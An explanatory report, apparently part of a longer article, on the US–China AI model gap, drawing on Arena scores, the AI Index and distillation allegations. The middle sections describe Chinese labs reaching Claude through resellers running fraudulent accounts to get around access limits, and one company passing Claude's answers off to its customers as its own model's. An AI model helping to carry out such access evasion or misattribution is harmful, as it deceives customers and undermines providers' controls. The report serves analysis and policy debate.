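Visitors to Arena don't pay for the answers, so price has no effect on their votes. For a business, price can matter more than a few dozen Arena points. Cheap models have been one of China's main advantages, but 祁 thinks that advantage is under pressure because some OpenAI and Google models now combine high capability with a low cost per task.

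A country can also have the best model and use AI less than others do. Fudan University's summary of the AI Index puts generative AI adoption in the United States at 28.3%, 24th in the world, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. China's government has made adoption a priority through its "AI Plus" programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services.

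Chinese models have also spread abroad. Chan says they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But download counts cover only models with public weights, and the best American models are mostly closed. Their developers earn far more from direct use.

The army tenders are one sign of government adoption in China. Anthropic describes another case, in which engineers used DeepSeek to build a case-management system for a city's police. But Anthropic knows about this because DeepSeek had passed the engineers' requests to Claude.

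### What is distillation?

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was collecting Claude's answers to train its own models, a technique called distillation. A developer sends many requests to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning or a full record of a long task, with its failed attempts and corrections. The student can learn from these how to reach a solution, as well as the solution itself.

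Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how Chinese laboratories get around this by buying access from resellers who run thousands of fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

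In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes lists the totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives the average per day.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
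| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of Qwen models, 3.5 to 3.7. Qwen 3.7 Max Preview was the top Chinese model on the text leaderboard in early July.

Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers the answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If a developer forwarded Arena requests to Claude in this way, its model's score would partly measure Claude. Anthropic's accounts of Moonshot and DeepSeek don't mention Arena. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so others can run the model and compare the answers.

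### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, so its claims need support from other sources. The US government has provided some. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' AI strategy.

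That report lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and another model. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Grok 4 came out that July, so Grok 4 can only have contributed to later versions.

Chinese documents also describe the practice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung found papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distil the reasoning of leading models.

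China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In June, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

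The evidence that Chinese developers train on American outputs is therefore fairly strong, but no one has measured how much this improved their models. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Chan told Congress that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese labs, which have also published real innovations.

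Arena scores allow a rough check, because some of the best Chinese models come from companies that the US agencies did not name. These include ByteDance, whose model was 39 points behind in March, and Baidu, which had the top Chinese model in May. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

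In the week of 6–12 July, Baidu's Ernie 5.1 was 37 points behind Claude Fable 5, and Alibaba's model was 30 behind. Leaving out the six accused companies would therefore have widened that week's gap by at most seven points. The difference grew a week later, when Kimi K3 arrived with a score 18 points above Ernie's. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation. Moonshot may simply be better at building models than Baidu, and a company that doesn't distil American models can still learn from Chinese competitors that do. But the scores suggest that Chinese companies could have come within about 40 points without the kind of campaign the agencies describe.

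### Would a small gap last without American models?

If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, the gap between their models and the best American ones depends on continued access to the American models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

That access is getting harder to obtain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports that new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. This is early evidence from Anthropic about its own product. Models that a company doesn't release are even better protected, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

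The gap on the text leaderboard widened between September and November 2026, but the new defences can't explain that. Kimi K3 had joined the leaderboard three months before Anthropic announced the defences, and the increase came from Google's new Gemini models. Any effect of the defences should appear in Chinese models whose training began after October.

Even then, it will be hard to separate from other causes. Chinese companies still have the exchanges they have already collected, and they may find other sources. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* predicts in its title that they will. Tighter limits on chips could slow them at the same time, because training an agent takes many attempts at each task, which requires a lot of computing power.

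祁 suggests that the lag could grow. In the past, Chinese developers could train their models on the outputs of a better Claude or GPT, so American progress helped them keep up. If American companies block this distillation while using their own best models to speed up research, they keep more of the benefit of each advance. 祁 adds that there isn't yet enough evidence that this has created a lasting gap.

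### What a high score does establish

A score close to the top is hard to reach, even when a developer trains on another model's outputs. Developers in many countries could have trained on the outputs of American models, yet South Korea, which ranked third by number of notable models in 2025, had only five. A model trained this way also needs a strong base model, good engineering and enough computing power.

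Chinese laboratories have developed their own methods to save computing power. DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which Zhipu has adopted, reduces the calculation and memory a model needs to handle text. Moonshot built a different system that can handle up to a million tokens at once. 祁 points out that American companies have also learned from Chinese work on efficiency.

A country's best model is also more informative about the country than, say, its fastest runner, because the country can copy the model onto as many computers as it has available. With enough chips, one good developer may be able to supply a whole economy.

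For customers, the main question is whether a Chinese model works well enough as a substitute, wherever its abilities came from, and Arena's blind votes are useful evidence on that. In March 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5, which anyone could download, was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, so it would be expected to get about 43% of the votes between the two. A foreign company worried about losing access to American models could run GLM-5 on its own computers, and no government could take back the copies.

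This is why open weights matter for exports. Chan argues that by releasing so few strong open-weight models, American companies give their Chinese competitors an important way to reach foreign users. Chan suggests that the government offer incentives to release more. The argument holds even if the best closed American models stay well ahead, because many customers don't need the best model.

### How analysts and officials have used the finding

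The AI Index came out on 13 April 2026, and analysts in both countries soon drew on it. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described the result as a new phase of competition in which technical advances bring smaller returns and infrastructure matters more than model scores.

Fudan University treats the gap as "essentially closed" and argues from this that the real difference lies in how each country uses AI. The United States concentrates money and talent in a few leading laboratories, while China, which accounts for 54.4% of new industrial robots worldwide, spreads AI through manufacturing. But Fudan also warns that existing tests can no longer measure real differences between the leading models. This undermines its claim that the gap has closed, since a small gap on a test that can't separate the best models is poor evidence that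 they are equal.

JPMorganChase credits the AI Index among the sources for its own framework, which compares the United States and China in seven areas, from hardware and energy to finance and military use. The bank argues that no single measure can assess the competition. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people assume.

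Chan's testimony came three days after the AI Index appeared and included one of its charts, though not the Arena comparison. Chan told the committee that Chinese models were still several months or more behind and that the competition also depended on computing power, adoption and the use of AI in industry.

American officials have been more concerned with why the models look so similar. In an April memo, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats worldwide to draw attention to the issue, according to a second analysis from Fudan University, which cites Reuters.

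Near-equal scores can support opposite policies on chips, depending on how Chinese companies caught up. Export controls look ineffective if the companies relied on their own ingenuity, but may be working if they relied on copying. Anthropic argues that the controls should stay because distillation on this scale also needs advanced chips. Chan takes a position in between, arguing that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.
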